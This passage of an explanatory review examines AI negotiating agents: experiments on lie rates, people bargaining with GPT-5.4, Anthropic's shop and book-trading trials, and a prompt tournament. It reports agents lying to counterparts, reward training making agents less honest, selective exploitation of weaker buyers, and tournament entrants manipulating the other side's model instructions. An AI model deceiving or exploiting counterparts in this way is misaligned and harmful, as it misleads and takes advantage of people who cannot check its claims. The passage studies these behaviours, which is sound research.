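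Zhu and colleagues also measured lying and arithmetic separately, since the ranking leaves them out. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40%, GPT-5.2 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32%, compared with 11% for Grok 4. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. The rate rose from 6% in the multi-issue exercises to 47% in the price haggle for o4-mini, and from 23% to 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues suggest that claims about costs, urgency and rival quotes are hard to check. That would be a particular problem for a person haggling alone with no quick way to verify them. However, these rates come from talks between agents and could differ when the counterpart is a person.

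Agents that lied more than their counterparts also took more of the surplus, but apparently not much more. A one-unit increase in the gap between two agents' lie rates was associated with a gain of 3.2 percentage points in surplus share. If a unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, Gemini 3 Pro's extra lying compared with Grok 4 would correspond to a gain of less than one point. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish what any particular lie earned.

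### Fair offers to people and to machines

Bargaining also depends on how people feel about the other side, and they may feel differently about a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested this with 78 participants at the University of Osaka, who played ten rounds of an alternating-offers game over 100 points against either another participant or GPT-5.4.

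Each game allows up to three offers, and the first player makes the first and the last. Each refusal multiplies the first player's eventual points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. We can work out what purely selfish players would do by starting at the end:

1. In the final stage, the first player could claim all 100 points.
2. One stage earlier, waiting for those 100 points is worth 60 to the first player, so the second player must offer 60 and can keep 40.
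3. At the start, waiting for those 40 points is worth 16 to the second player, so the first player needs to offer only 16.

GPT-5.4 was far more generous than that. When it went first, it offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 games. People offered each other 41.7 points on average, so GPT-5.4 bargained about as hard as they did.

In a third version, the agent's earnings could go to a person. Each participant had a 50% chance of receiving their own earnings, and otherwise received those of an agent that had played someone else.

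| | Against a person | Against the agent | Against an agent whose earnings may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| People's average points when going first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average points when going second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Games with no agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

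People offered the agent less than they offered one another, and on average they didn't become more generous when its earnings might benefit someone. But they became much more willing to accept its unfair offers, which Fu and colleagues define as anything below 50. Rejecting such an offer punishes a machine in the second version but might cost another participant money in the third. The researchers didn't spell this out and told participants only that their own pay might depend on an agent's earnings. Many participants later reported that this rule hadn't strongly affected their decisions.

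People did slightly worse against the agent than against another person when they went second, but better when they went first. Averaged over both roles, they earned 46.5 points against the agent and 44.7 against one another, so people were not the weaker side in this game. The joint gain didn't fall either. Judging by the stage at which each game ended, it was about 89 points between two people, about 91 between a person and the agent, and about 95 when the agent's earnings might go to a person.

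When the agent reduced the total, it did so by refusing offers. In the second version it turned down 20 opening offers, and each time it ended up with less than if it had accepted. Its counteroffers gave the person 58 points on average and left 42 for itself. After the discount for delay, those shares were worth about 35 and 17 points, so nearly half of the total was lost.

A firm could use the third result by having its agent mention the shop owner or the small business behind it, which might get people to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. But because GPT-5.4 almost always offered 40, the experiment can't show whether anyone would accept 20 for the same reason.

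The wider literature that Fu and colleagues review is mixed. In a repeated game of single take-it-or-leave-it offers, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected bad offers from an AI more often than similar offers from people. Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with language-model suppliers, and the results mostly resembled those of bargaining between people. The suppliers got higher wholesale prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

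None of these experiments aimed to recruit novice, older or otherwise vulnerable negotiators. The Osaka participants were students with an average age of 23, and 86% of them used ChatGPT regularly. The closest evidence in the review comes from Shen and Jin (2024), who used imagined consumer negotiations. People adjusted their counteroffers less when facing an algorithm because they assumed its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was especially strong among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds. If it carries over to real purchases, the people with the least money may be the least likely to challenge an agent's price.

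### When a person's own agent is weaker

A person who sends an agent no longer has to judge the other side's offers, but depends on the agent's competence. Some of the models in *PieArena* made mistakes that a principal might never see. GPT-5.2 got its calculations right 100% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% for GPT-4.1. An agent that can't work out what a package is worth may trade away something its principal cares about. ERNIE 4.5 kept to its walk-away limit in only 95% of cases, so it sometimes accepted a deal worse than no deal.

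*Scaffolding*, meaning extra software around a model, can correct some of this. Zhu and colleagues built a version that prompts the model to track what each side seems to want, then set goals and tactics for the next message. They tested it in SnyderMed by pairing each model with a copy of itself. The figures below are shares of the best joint gain.

| Model | Without scaffolding | With scaffolding | Change (percentage points) |
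|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% | +1.7 |
| Grok 3 | 85.4% | 96.2% | +10.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% | +9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% | +10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% | +10.6 |

Without scaffolding, the last three models did significantly worse than the student pairs, but no model did with it. The strongest models gained little because they were already close to the maximum. Scaffolding also helped weaker models catch up when they faced other models, mainly in the multi-issue exercises.

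This is more encouraging for a person with a cheap agent than the finding that longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. But in multi-issue talks, scaffolding, which adds instructions, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy from 80% to 57%. If the stronger side uses scaffolding too, the weaker side may close only part of the gap.

### Advice, coaching or delegation

People can also keep some of the bargaining for themselves. A different team, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave 243 people access to an AI assistant in the three-player chip-trading game that earlier researchers had used to compare people, language models and Bayesian agents. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

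- An *advisor* suggested an offer or reply, which the person could change.
- A *coach* commented on a move the person had already drafted.
- A *delegate* made the move itself, and the person couldn't stop it.

All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everyone in a game had access to the same kind of help and decided each turn whether to use it, without the other players knowing. The baseline was the 72 all-human groups from the earlier study, which achieved 53.7% of the best joint gain.

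| Assistant | Participants who used it for at least one offer | Change in joint gain (percentage points) | Participants who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 72% | +0.6 | 44% |
| Coach | 62% | +2.6 | 15% |
| Delegate | 65% | +8.4 | 19% |

(The remaining 21% of participants would rather have had no assistant.)

Zhu and colleagues describe the delegate's effect on the group as significant in their abstract, but it is not significant after their own correction for making three comparisons, which raises the p-value from 0.033 to 0.10. The average person gained 2.8 points with access to a delegate, but this is the group's gain divided by three, so it isn't separate evidence. The researchers also divide the 2.8 points by the proportion of people who used the delegate, which gives 4.3 points per user. This figure would isolate the benefit of delegating only if one player's delegate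 had no effect on the other players, and they acknowledge that it probably did.

There is no sign that the delegates' users gained at the expense of other players. Players who never used the delegate for an offer averaged 21.8% of the best joint gain, compared with 20.1% for users in the same games and 17.9% for players in the all-human groups. The difference from the all-human groups could be due to chance, or to selection, since better bargainers may have preferred to play for themselves.

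Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to a *human filter*, meaning that people edited or ignored good suggestions when they could. People changed 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 31% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. But accepted trades made with the advisor's help were nearly as common as the delegate's and created almost as much value, with an average joint gain of 3.20 compared with 3.29. Most of the difference came from offers people made without help, which created 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. People may have followed the example of the delegate's offers, or they may have given the delegate their hardest turns. The advisor also took about 10 seconds of a 60-second turn to respond, which left people less time to think.

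The experiment suggests that people's preference for control could leave them worse off even when their agent is competent. A person with a poor agent has more reason to want a veto. The experiment doesn't test how a weak agent fares against a strong one, because every group shared one model.

### A shopkeeper that people exploited

People can be the stronger side. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. During the first phase, staff talked it into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

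Some of these sales may only have transferred money to the buyers. Anthropic reports the shop's losses but not what the cubes were worth to the buyers, so we can't tell how much of the loss was waste.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and let the shopkeeper see what it had paid for its stock. Anthropic also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which was one of the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

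Some customers still took advantage of the AI shopkeeper. One persuaded it, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. *Wall Street Journal* reporters, whom Anthropic invited to test the system, found ways to get free goods. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent that gives way so easily represents its principal poorly. However, the experiment had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and the staff were looking for flaws, so ordinary customers might have done much less damage.

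### What an agent owes the other side

In October 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* brought this problem to wider attention. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the story, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company was asking law firms how lawyers represent their clients while respecting fair outcomes. Anthropic is examining "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It declined to comment, according to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, and neither NDTV Profit nor Realtid describes any finished rules.

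The first argument for loyalty is that the agent bargains with its principal's money. If a buyer's agent could get a bicycle for $55 but pays $70 because that seems fairer, it has given away $15 of its principal's money. It may also have misjudged who needs the money. A seller who pleads hardship could be bluffing, and agents that reward such pleas would encourage more of them. Fairness also has several reasonable definitions, and a principal may not share the one that a developer chose. The other side can look after its own interests, ideally with its own agent.

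That last point is weaker when the other side is a person who is tired, inexperienced or unable to check what the agent claims. Principals also may not want everything an agent could get for them. Many people who would happily pay $55 for a bicycle wouldn't want their agent to invent a rival seller to get that price. And ruthless agents can miss trades that would have benefited their own principals, as Cao and colleagues' selfish pairs did when their messages weren't binding.

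Much of the conflict disappears if the limits apply to methods instead of prices. An agent can refuse to lie, to trick a counterpart into revealing its instructions or to accept an offer that is obviously a mistake, and still ask for a high price. The evidence so far suggests that principals would lose little from such restraint. In *PieArena*, lying was associated with only slightly larger shares. In Anthropic's September book-trading experiment, which Realtid describes, half of the 201 participants' agents had instructions to be ruthless and half had instructions to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from Haiku to Opus raised the result by six times as much. Ruthlessness might bring larger gains when the stakes are higher than a book or the counterpart is a person.

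A limit on price is harder to justify as a general rule, because the agent would need to know how weak its counterpart is and what a fair price would be. It makes more sense where the weakness is obvious, such as when a customer has clearly misread the terms.

An honest agent also needs some protection from dishonest ones. NDTV Profit reports that one idea under consideration is a digitally signed document that verifies a user's instructions and objectives and the rules the agent must follow. Two agents could then check that both had orders not to lie, but the signature wouldn't prove that either agent obeys them. The document would also have to leave out the user's limit.

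Norms of this kind restrain the stronger agent, which helps people who bargain in person more than those whose own agent is incompetent. An agent that wrongly believes its principal would accept $30 for the bicycle can lose its principal money even when the buyer is honest. To address incompetent agents, Anthropic's researchers look to the rules for human intermediaries. According to Realtid, they compare agents with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price and pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether the agent has understood its client.

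## Learned strategy or stable trait

A certificate for negotiating agents is useful only if an agent that bargains fairly in the test also bargains fairly in the market. That depends on where its bargaining style comes from. If a model's greed is a *stable trait*, it persists across games, roles, counterparts and instructions, so a few tests should reveal it. If the greed is a *learned strategy*, the model acquired it because training rewarded it, or adopts it because it suits the situation. Such an agent may pass the test and then bargain greedily where greed earns more.

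A principal can avoid a greedy trait only by choosing another model, but a greedy strategy may disappear if the principal rewrites the instructions or the developer changes the reward.

### What each explanation predicts

If greed is a stable trait, the model that asks for the most in one setting should also ask for the most in others. Each model's asking price can still vary between settings, just as pushy people push less when the other side can easily leave.

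Suppose three models sell the bicycle, first to buyers who have nowhere else to go and then to buyers who have a shop nearby. Their average asking prices might follow either of these patterns:

| Seller | Trait: no shop | Trait: shop nearby | Strategy: no shop | Strategy: shop nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $90 | $80 | $90 | $65 |
| Q | $80 | $70 | $80 | $75 |
| R | $70 | $60 | $70 | $70 |

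In both patterns, the three models' average asking price falls from $80 when the buyer is stuck to $70 when the buyer can leave, so the average alone can't distinguish the patterns. In the trait pattern, each model lowers its price by $10, and P's price remains the highest. In the strategy pattern, P's price is the highest of the three when the buyer is stuck and the lowest when the buyer can leave.

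We can put a number on the difference by comparing two kinds of variance (the average squared distance from the mean):

consistency = variance between models' averages ÷ (variance between models' averages + variance from models reacting differently)

The consistency is 100% for the trait pattern, because all three models react to the shop in the same way, and 30% for the strategy pattern. With real data, a researcher would first have to subtract the random variation between runs, which would otherwise look like differences in how the models react.

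The same comparison works for other changes. If the two sides will trade again next month, a greedy seller risks retaliation, so a model that is greedy as a strategy should lower its demands more than one that was never greedy. A model with a greedy trait should stay greedier than the other models even when this loses it future business. If greed is a trait, the order of the models from most to least greedy should also stay the same when they buy instead of sell, or negotiate a job contract instead of the price of a bicycle. The order should also hold when every model is told to be fair, although all of them might then ask for less.

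If models rank in the same order by results across negotiations, the ranking could reflect ability rather than greed. A model might get better terms everywhere because it calculates well and notices when its counterpart is bluffing. To show that a model is inclined to exploit others, researchers have to look at its conduct, such as its opening demands, concessions and false statements.

### Habits that training leaves behind

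After training, a learned strategy can look just like a trait, because a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed and it doesn't learn from the deals it loses. The agent that practised only with a yielding partner keeps making the same high demand of a wary one, even though a lower demand would earn it more. Someone who saw only these negotiations would reasonably call the agent greedy by nature.

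The two explanations therefore differ partly in degree, and in practice they can be distinguished by what it takes to change the behaviour. If a sentence in the prompt is enough, the agent was adapting to its situation. If the behaviour persists despite instructions but changes after a short period of practice with different partners, it is a habit left by training. If it returns after the developer has trained it away, or persists in games unlike the ones the developer used, it should be called a trait, whatever its origin.

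This also affects how long a certificate would remain valid. If the behaviour is a habit, a test result holds until the developer next updates the model, but if it depends on the prompt, the result covers only the prompts tested.

This question is harder to answer in people, because psychologists can't retrain someone's temperament and compare the result with an untouched copy. They can, however, watch the same person bargain with several partners. Together, Elfenbein and colleagues' twins study and the study of groups of four suggest that a person can have a stable way of bargaining without getting stable results. There is no reason to expect a closer link between approach and results in AI agents, and a model's uneven results against different counterparts don't by themselves show that it changed its approach.

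### Ruthless and cooperative book traders

Anthropic's Project Swap compared the effects of changing an agent's model and changing its instructions. Each of the 201 participants, all employees in six offices, brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes. An agent then pitched and haggled for them on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic score how well each agent had served the person it represented. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

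The model mattered more than the instructions. In the figures Realtid reports, ruthless agents led cooperative ones by 0.02, a sixth of the gain from moving from Haiku to Opus. Requests for aggressive bargaining had made no clear difference in Project Deal.

The instructions changed how the agents behaved, even though the gap in scores was small. NDTV Profit reports that the cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that every participant would get one. An agent that does this when its instructions favour cooperation isn't greedy in all circumstances. The scores measure only what the agents obtained, so the small gap doesn't establish a trait, though a trait should survive a change of instructions. It means that this generosity left the agents' principals only slightly worse off on average.

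The book exchange also gave ruthless agents little chance to gain an advantage. A bicycle seller can push the price up a dollar at a time, but someone who wants a good summer read gains mostly when their agent holds out for a better title, which only works if the agent knows which title is better.

The agents knew this only roughly. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Still, an agent that refused one book to hold out for another would be wrong about which one its principal preferred in about 39% of pairs.

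If a wrong choice lost as much value as a right one gained, holding out would be worth only 22% of its value with perfect knowledge (0.61 − 0.39). The reduction is probably smaller in practice, because agents are more likely to confuse two books that a person likes about equally. Even so, an agent that knew its principal well might gain considerably more from ruthlessness.

The same problem complicates the result for models. Opus may have haggled better than Haiku, or it may have learned more from the same short interview and pursued more suitable books. Neither explanation would show that Opus is more inclined to exploit anyone.

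Anthropic found that the agents traded well across the market as a whole, and that results fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their participants. Most of the joint loss therefore came from missing information rather than hard bargaining. The 0.02 gap doesn't show whether ruthlessness added to that loss, because a gap between two groups in the same market could come from a transfer between them, a joint loss or both.

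### A tournament of prompts

Project Swap varied a simple choice between two attitudes, while a much larger experiment let people write whatever instructions they liked. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025; final version in PNAS, 2026), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries, ranging from students to experienced negotiators, to write prompts for negotiating agents. The agents competed in February 2025, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, so they ran on models that are now old.

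Participants first tested their prompts on the sale of a used lamp, then submitted them for the sale of a used table, a scenario they hadn't seen. After getting feedback, they had five days to revise. In the final round, each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Across all rounds, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations.

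Vaccaro and colleagues used GPT-4.5 to rate every prompt from 0 to 100 on two qualities. *Warmth* meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. *Dominance* meant being firm and forceful and pressing one's own interests. The two aren't opposites, and a prompt could score high on both. The researchers then fitted a simple model to each outcome:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

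Here β₁ is the difference in outcome associated with one extra point of warmth when dominance is the same, and β₂ is the equivalent for dominance. To model whether a deal happened, they used a version suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | More | Fewer |
| Own points in multi-issue talks, counting impasses | More | No significant difference |
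| Own points in multi-issue talks, completed deals only | Fewer | More |
| Joint value in multi-issue talks, counting impasses | More | No significant difference |

In the price negotiations, warm agents and dominant agents each claimed more value when the researchers included negotiations that ended without a deal. Among completed deals, dominant agents again claimed more.

Warm agents created more joint value, apparently because fewer of their negotiations ended in impasse. The advantage disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals, so there is no sign that warmth helped agents find better trades across issues.

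The evidence that dominance *causes* impasses is weaker. The researchers say dominance raises the risk of impasse, but they also report no significant effects on outcomes other than value claiming. Dominance and impasses were both associated with longer conversations, but talks that are going badly also tend to last longer, so the length may result from disagreement.

Warmth was also not assigned at random. People who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, for instance by telling the agent to find out what its counterpart needed. The low p-values (below 0.001 for most of the warmth results) make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out other differences between the prompts, and they don't mean that the effect is large.

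### Tone, offers and preparation

A personality written into a prompt might change the agent's offers or only the wording around them. The transcripts show a clear change in wording. Warm agents used more positive language, thanked their counterparts more often and asked more questions, and all three habits were associated with reaching deals. Asking questions affects more than tone, though, because the answers can reveal which concessions the other side would mind least.

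The lower points per deal suggest that warm agents made softer offers as well as using warmer wording, but the gap could also arise because warm agents close deals with difficult counterparts that cold agents lose. Suppose half of an agent's counterparts are easygoing and leave it a surplus of $40, while the other half are difficult and leave it $10. A warm agent that closes every deal averages $25 per deal. A cold agent that gets the same terms from each kind of counterpart but loses all the difficult ones averages $40 per deal, even though the warm agent conceded no more to anyone. Counting impasses, the warm agent earns $25 per negotiation and the cold one $20.

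A researcher could settle this by separating the offers from the wording. One agent would choose the prices, and another model would write the messages in a warm or cold tone without changing those prices. Testing hard and soft offers in both tones would show how much of the effect comes from the offers and how much from the tone. TERMS-Bench already separates price from wording in its simulated counterparts, so the method is practical, but this test would need counterparts that can react to tone, either people or language models.

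Some entrants wrote warmth into their prompts only to win. One told its agent, named Therapist 2.0, that it was a therapist, not a negotiator, and should first build rapport. According to MIT Sloan, the entrant also told it to use what it learned by listening to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal". The agent reached deals, created value, claimed value and left its counterparts satisfied. It would score high on a test of friendliness, but it was friendly in order to get as much as possible for its principal.

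Another entrant built an agent called The Art of the Deal to win by ruthless tactics, with no regard for fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and so many negotiations ended without a deal that it struggled to claim value even for itself. The agent couldn't learn from this because each negotiation was separate and one-off. Only the people who wrote the prompts could correct the problem, by revising them between rounds. Within the tournament, a ruthless prompt therefore worked much like a trait, making the agent behave the same way whether or not that helped it.

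The prompt that earned the most points in multi-issue talks focused on preparation more than on personality. It told the agent to work out its goals, the importance of each issue, its walk-away point and the counterpart's likely priorities before negotiating, and to keep that analysis private. Vaccaro and colleagues place it in the 99th percentile for joint value, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction rating. Some other agents did well by manipulating the instructions the other side's model was following.

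These results show that instructions can make a large difference, which seems to contradict Project Deal and Project Swap. The kind of instruction probably explains much of the discrepancy. In Project Deal, the agents got their style from a short interview, with requests such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first" (an example from The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*). A request like that tells an agent what attitude to take, whereas the best prompts in the competition gave it a procedure that its author had tested and revised. A capable model may already do most of what it would do if told to be tough, but it may not work through its walk-away point and its counterpart's priorities unless someone tells it to.

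The competition is less informative about differences between models, because the entrants designed only the prompts. It also can't show whether an agent singles out weaker counterparts, because the researchers' fitted formula, like the ranking formula in *PieArena*, has no term for how a particular pair of agents interacts.

### When ruthlessness pays

Ruthless agents did slightly better than cooperative ones in Project Swap and worse than warm ones in the MIT competition. The consequences of a failed negotiation could explain this difference. In the competition, both agents got nothing from a negotiation that broke down. On an open trading floor, an agent that offends one trader can try another, so it loses less from a breakdown. The models and the definitions of success also differed, so this explanation is only plausible.

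Jared Curhan, one of the MIT researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when the imbalance of power is extreme, because a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side is cold. This is a caveat rather than a finding of the competition, but it implies that negotiators lose least by being cold to weak counterparts.

To see what follows, suppose that a cold bicycle seller gets $85 when a sale goes through and a warm one gets $75. A warm seller closes 95% of its sales with any buyer. A cold seller also closes 95% with buyers who have nowhere else to go, but only 60% with buyers who can go to a shop. The seller would accept $40, so its average surplus is:

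| Seller's manner | Buyer with a shop nearby | Buyer with nowhere else to go |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | $33.25 | $33.25 |
| Cold | $27.00 | $42.75 |

A seller that learns from its earnings and can tell which buyers are able to leave will learn to be warm to those buyers and cold to the rest. It can learn this selective exploitation without any ill will towards weak buyers. A seller whose warmth or coldness was a stable trait would treat both groups alike.

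The example also shows that a test could mislead if it used only well-informed counterparts with good alternatives. The agent would seem charming and rarely lose a sale, but it could later charge every stranded buyer an extra $10. A useful test would have to include counterparts who can't walk away.

### The evidence on each side

Several findings look like evidence of stable traits. The models in TERMS-Bench kept their bargaining styles whatever type of counterpart they faced, and in the supply-chain study a model's provider helped predict how the model divided the surplus. In Anthropic's two markets, the model mattered more than instructions about attitude.

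The results from Anthropic's two markets are the weakest evidence here of a greedy trait, because they compare the outcomes of a large model with those of a small one. They show that Opus is good at getting what its principal wants. TERMS-Bench is better evidence, since it measured how the agents' offers changed. But its simulated counterparts hardly ever walked out over a tough offer, so the agents had little reason to change their style.

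Other findings fit a learned strategy better than a stable trait. Reward training made agents greedier and less honest, and instructions to be more patient changed how the two sides split the surplus. The small networks that Cao and colleagues trained took more from generous partners when name tags let them recognise who they were dealing with.

Models also behave unevenly across roles and games, which a broad trait doesn't explain well. In Ríos and colleagues' price game, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did clearly worse as a buyer than as a seller, and in *PieArena*, o4-mini lied far more often when price was the only issue. A model's honesty in one kind of negotiation is therefore an unreliable guide to its honesty in another. These comparisons don't entirely rule out traits, since every model might lie more when price is the only issue while their ranking by honesty stays the same.

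On balance, the evidence fits habits learned in training better than fixed traits. A learned habit would explain why a model keeps its style from one counterpart to the next and why further training can change that style so quickly. It would also explain why a model that bargains hard in one role or game may not in another, if its training covered them unevenly. This evidence is indirect, however, because the studies of consistency mostly used finished commercial models whose training is secret, while the studies of training mostly used small models in one or two games. A large commercial model might be harder to change than Qwen3-8B was.

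### An experiment that would tell them apart

Researchers could test the two explanations directly by taking the same models through many kinds of negotiation, before and after training. They would need models whose parameters they can change, which rules out most commercial ones. Suppose they chose six such models from different developers and made four versions of each:

- the model as released
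- a version trained on its own payoff with partners that yield to high demands
- a version trained on its own payoff with partners that walk away from high demands
- a version trained for the same length of time on something unrelated, such as arithmetic

The arithmetic version is a control. Any further training can change a model's behaviour, and without this version the researchers might mistake such a change for an effect of bargaining practice.

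The agents would practice bargaining only over prices. The tests would cover a price negotiation, a contract with several issues and a series of repeated trades, with each agent playing both roles. The agents would face four scripted counterparts, two that concede readily and two that don't, and one of each pair would have a good alternative to fall back on. Each agent would negotiate with no instructions about style, with instructions to be fair, and with instructions to get as much as possible.

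That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations. With 100 negotiations per combination, each version of a model would take part in 7,200 negotiations, and the 24 versions together in 172,800. The MIT competition held slightly more, so the experiment is not too large to run.

The researchers would record opening demands, concessions and false claims as well as each side's surplus, to distinguish a greedy agent from a skilful one. They could then calculate how consistent each kind of conduct was across the 72 combinations, and compare how the six models ranked before and after training.

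| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| The order changes with the counterpart or the instructions, without any training | A strategy that the agent adapts to its situation |
| The order is stable until training, then depends on which partners the model practised with | A habit left by training |
| The order is stable across all the tests and survives both kinds of bargaining practice | A stable trait |

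The multi-issue contracts and repeated trades matter most for showing whether a habit is narrow or broad. If a model that learned greed while haggling over prices is also greedier over start dates and vacation days, the training has produced something close to a trait. If the greed appears only in price haggling, a developer could probably remove it with fairly narrow retraining.

A second stage would measure how hard the greed is to train away. The researchers would retrain the versions that had practised with yielding partners, this time with partners that walk away, and count how many negotiations it took for their opening demands to fall halfway to those of the wary-partner versions. They would then return the models to yielding partners to see whether the greed came back faster than it had first developed. Faster relearning would suggest that the retraining had only suppressed the habit.

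The experiment couldn't show that any trait was there from the beginning. The models went through long training before release, which their developers rarely describe in full, and a tendency that survives every later change may still have started as a strategy that once worked.
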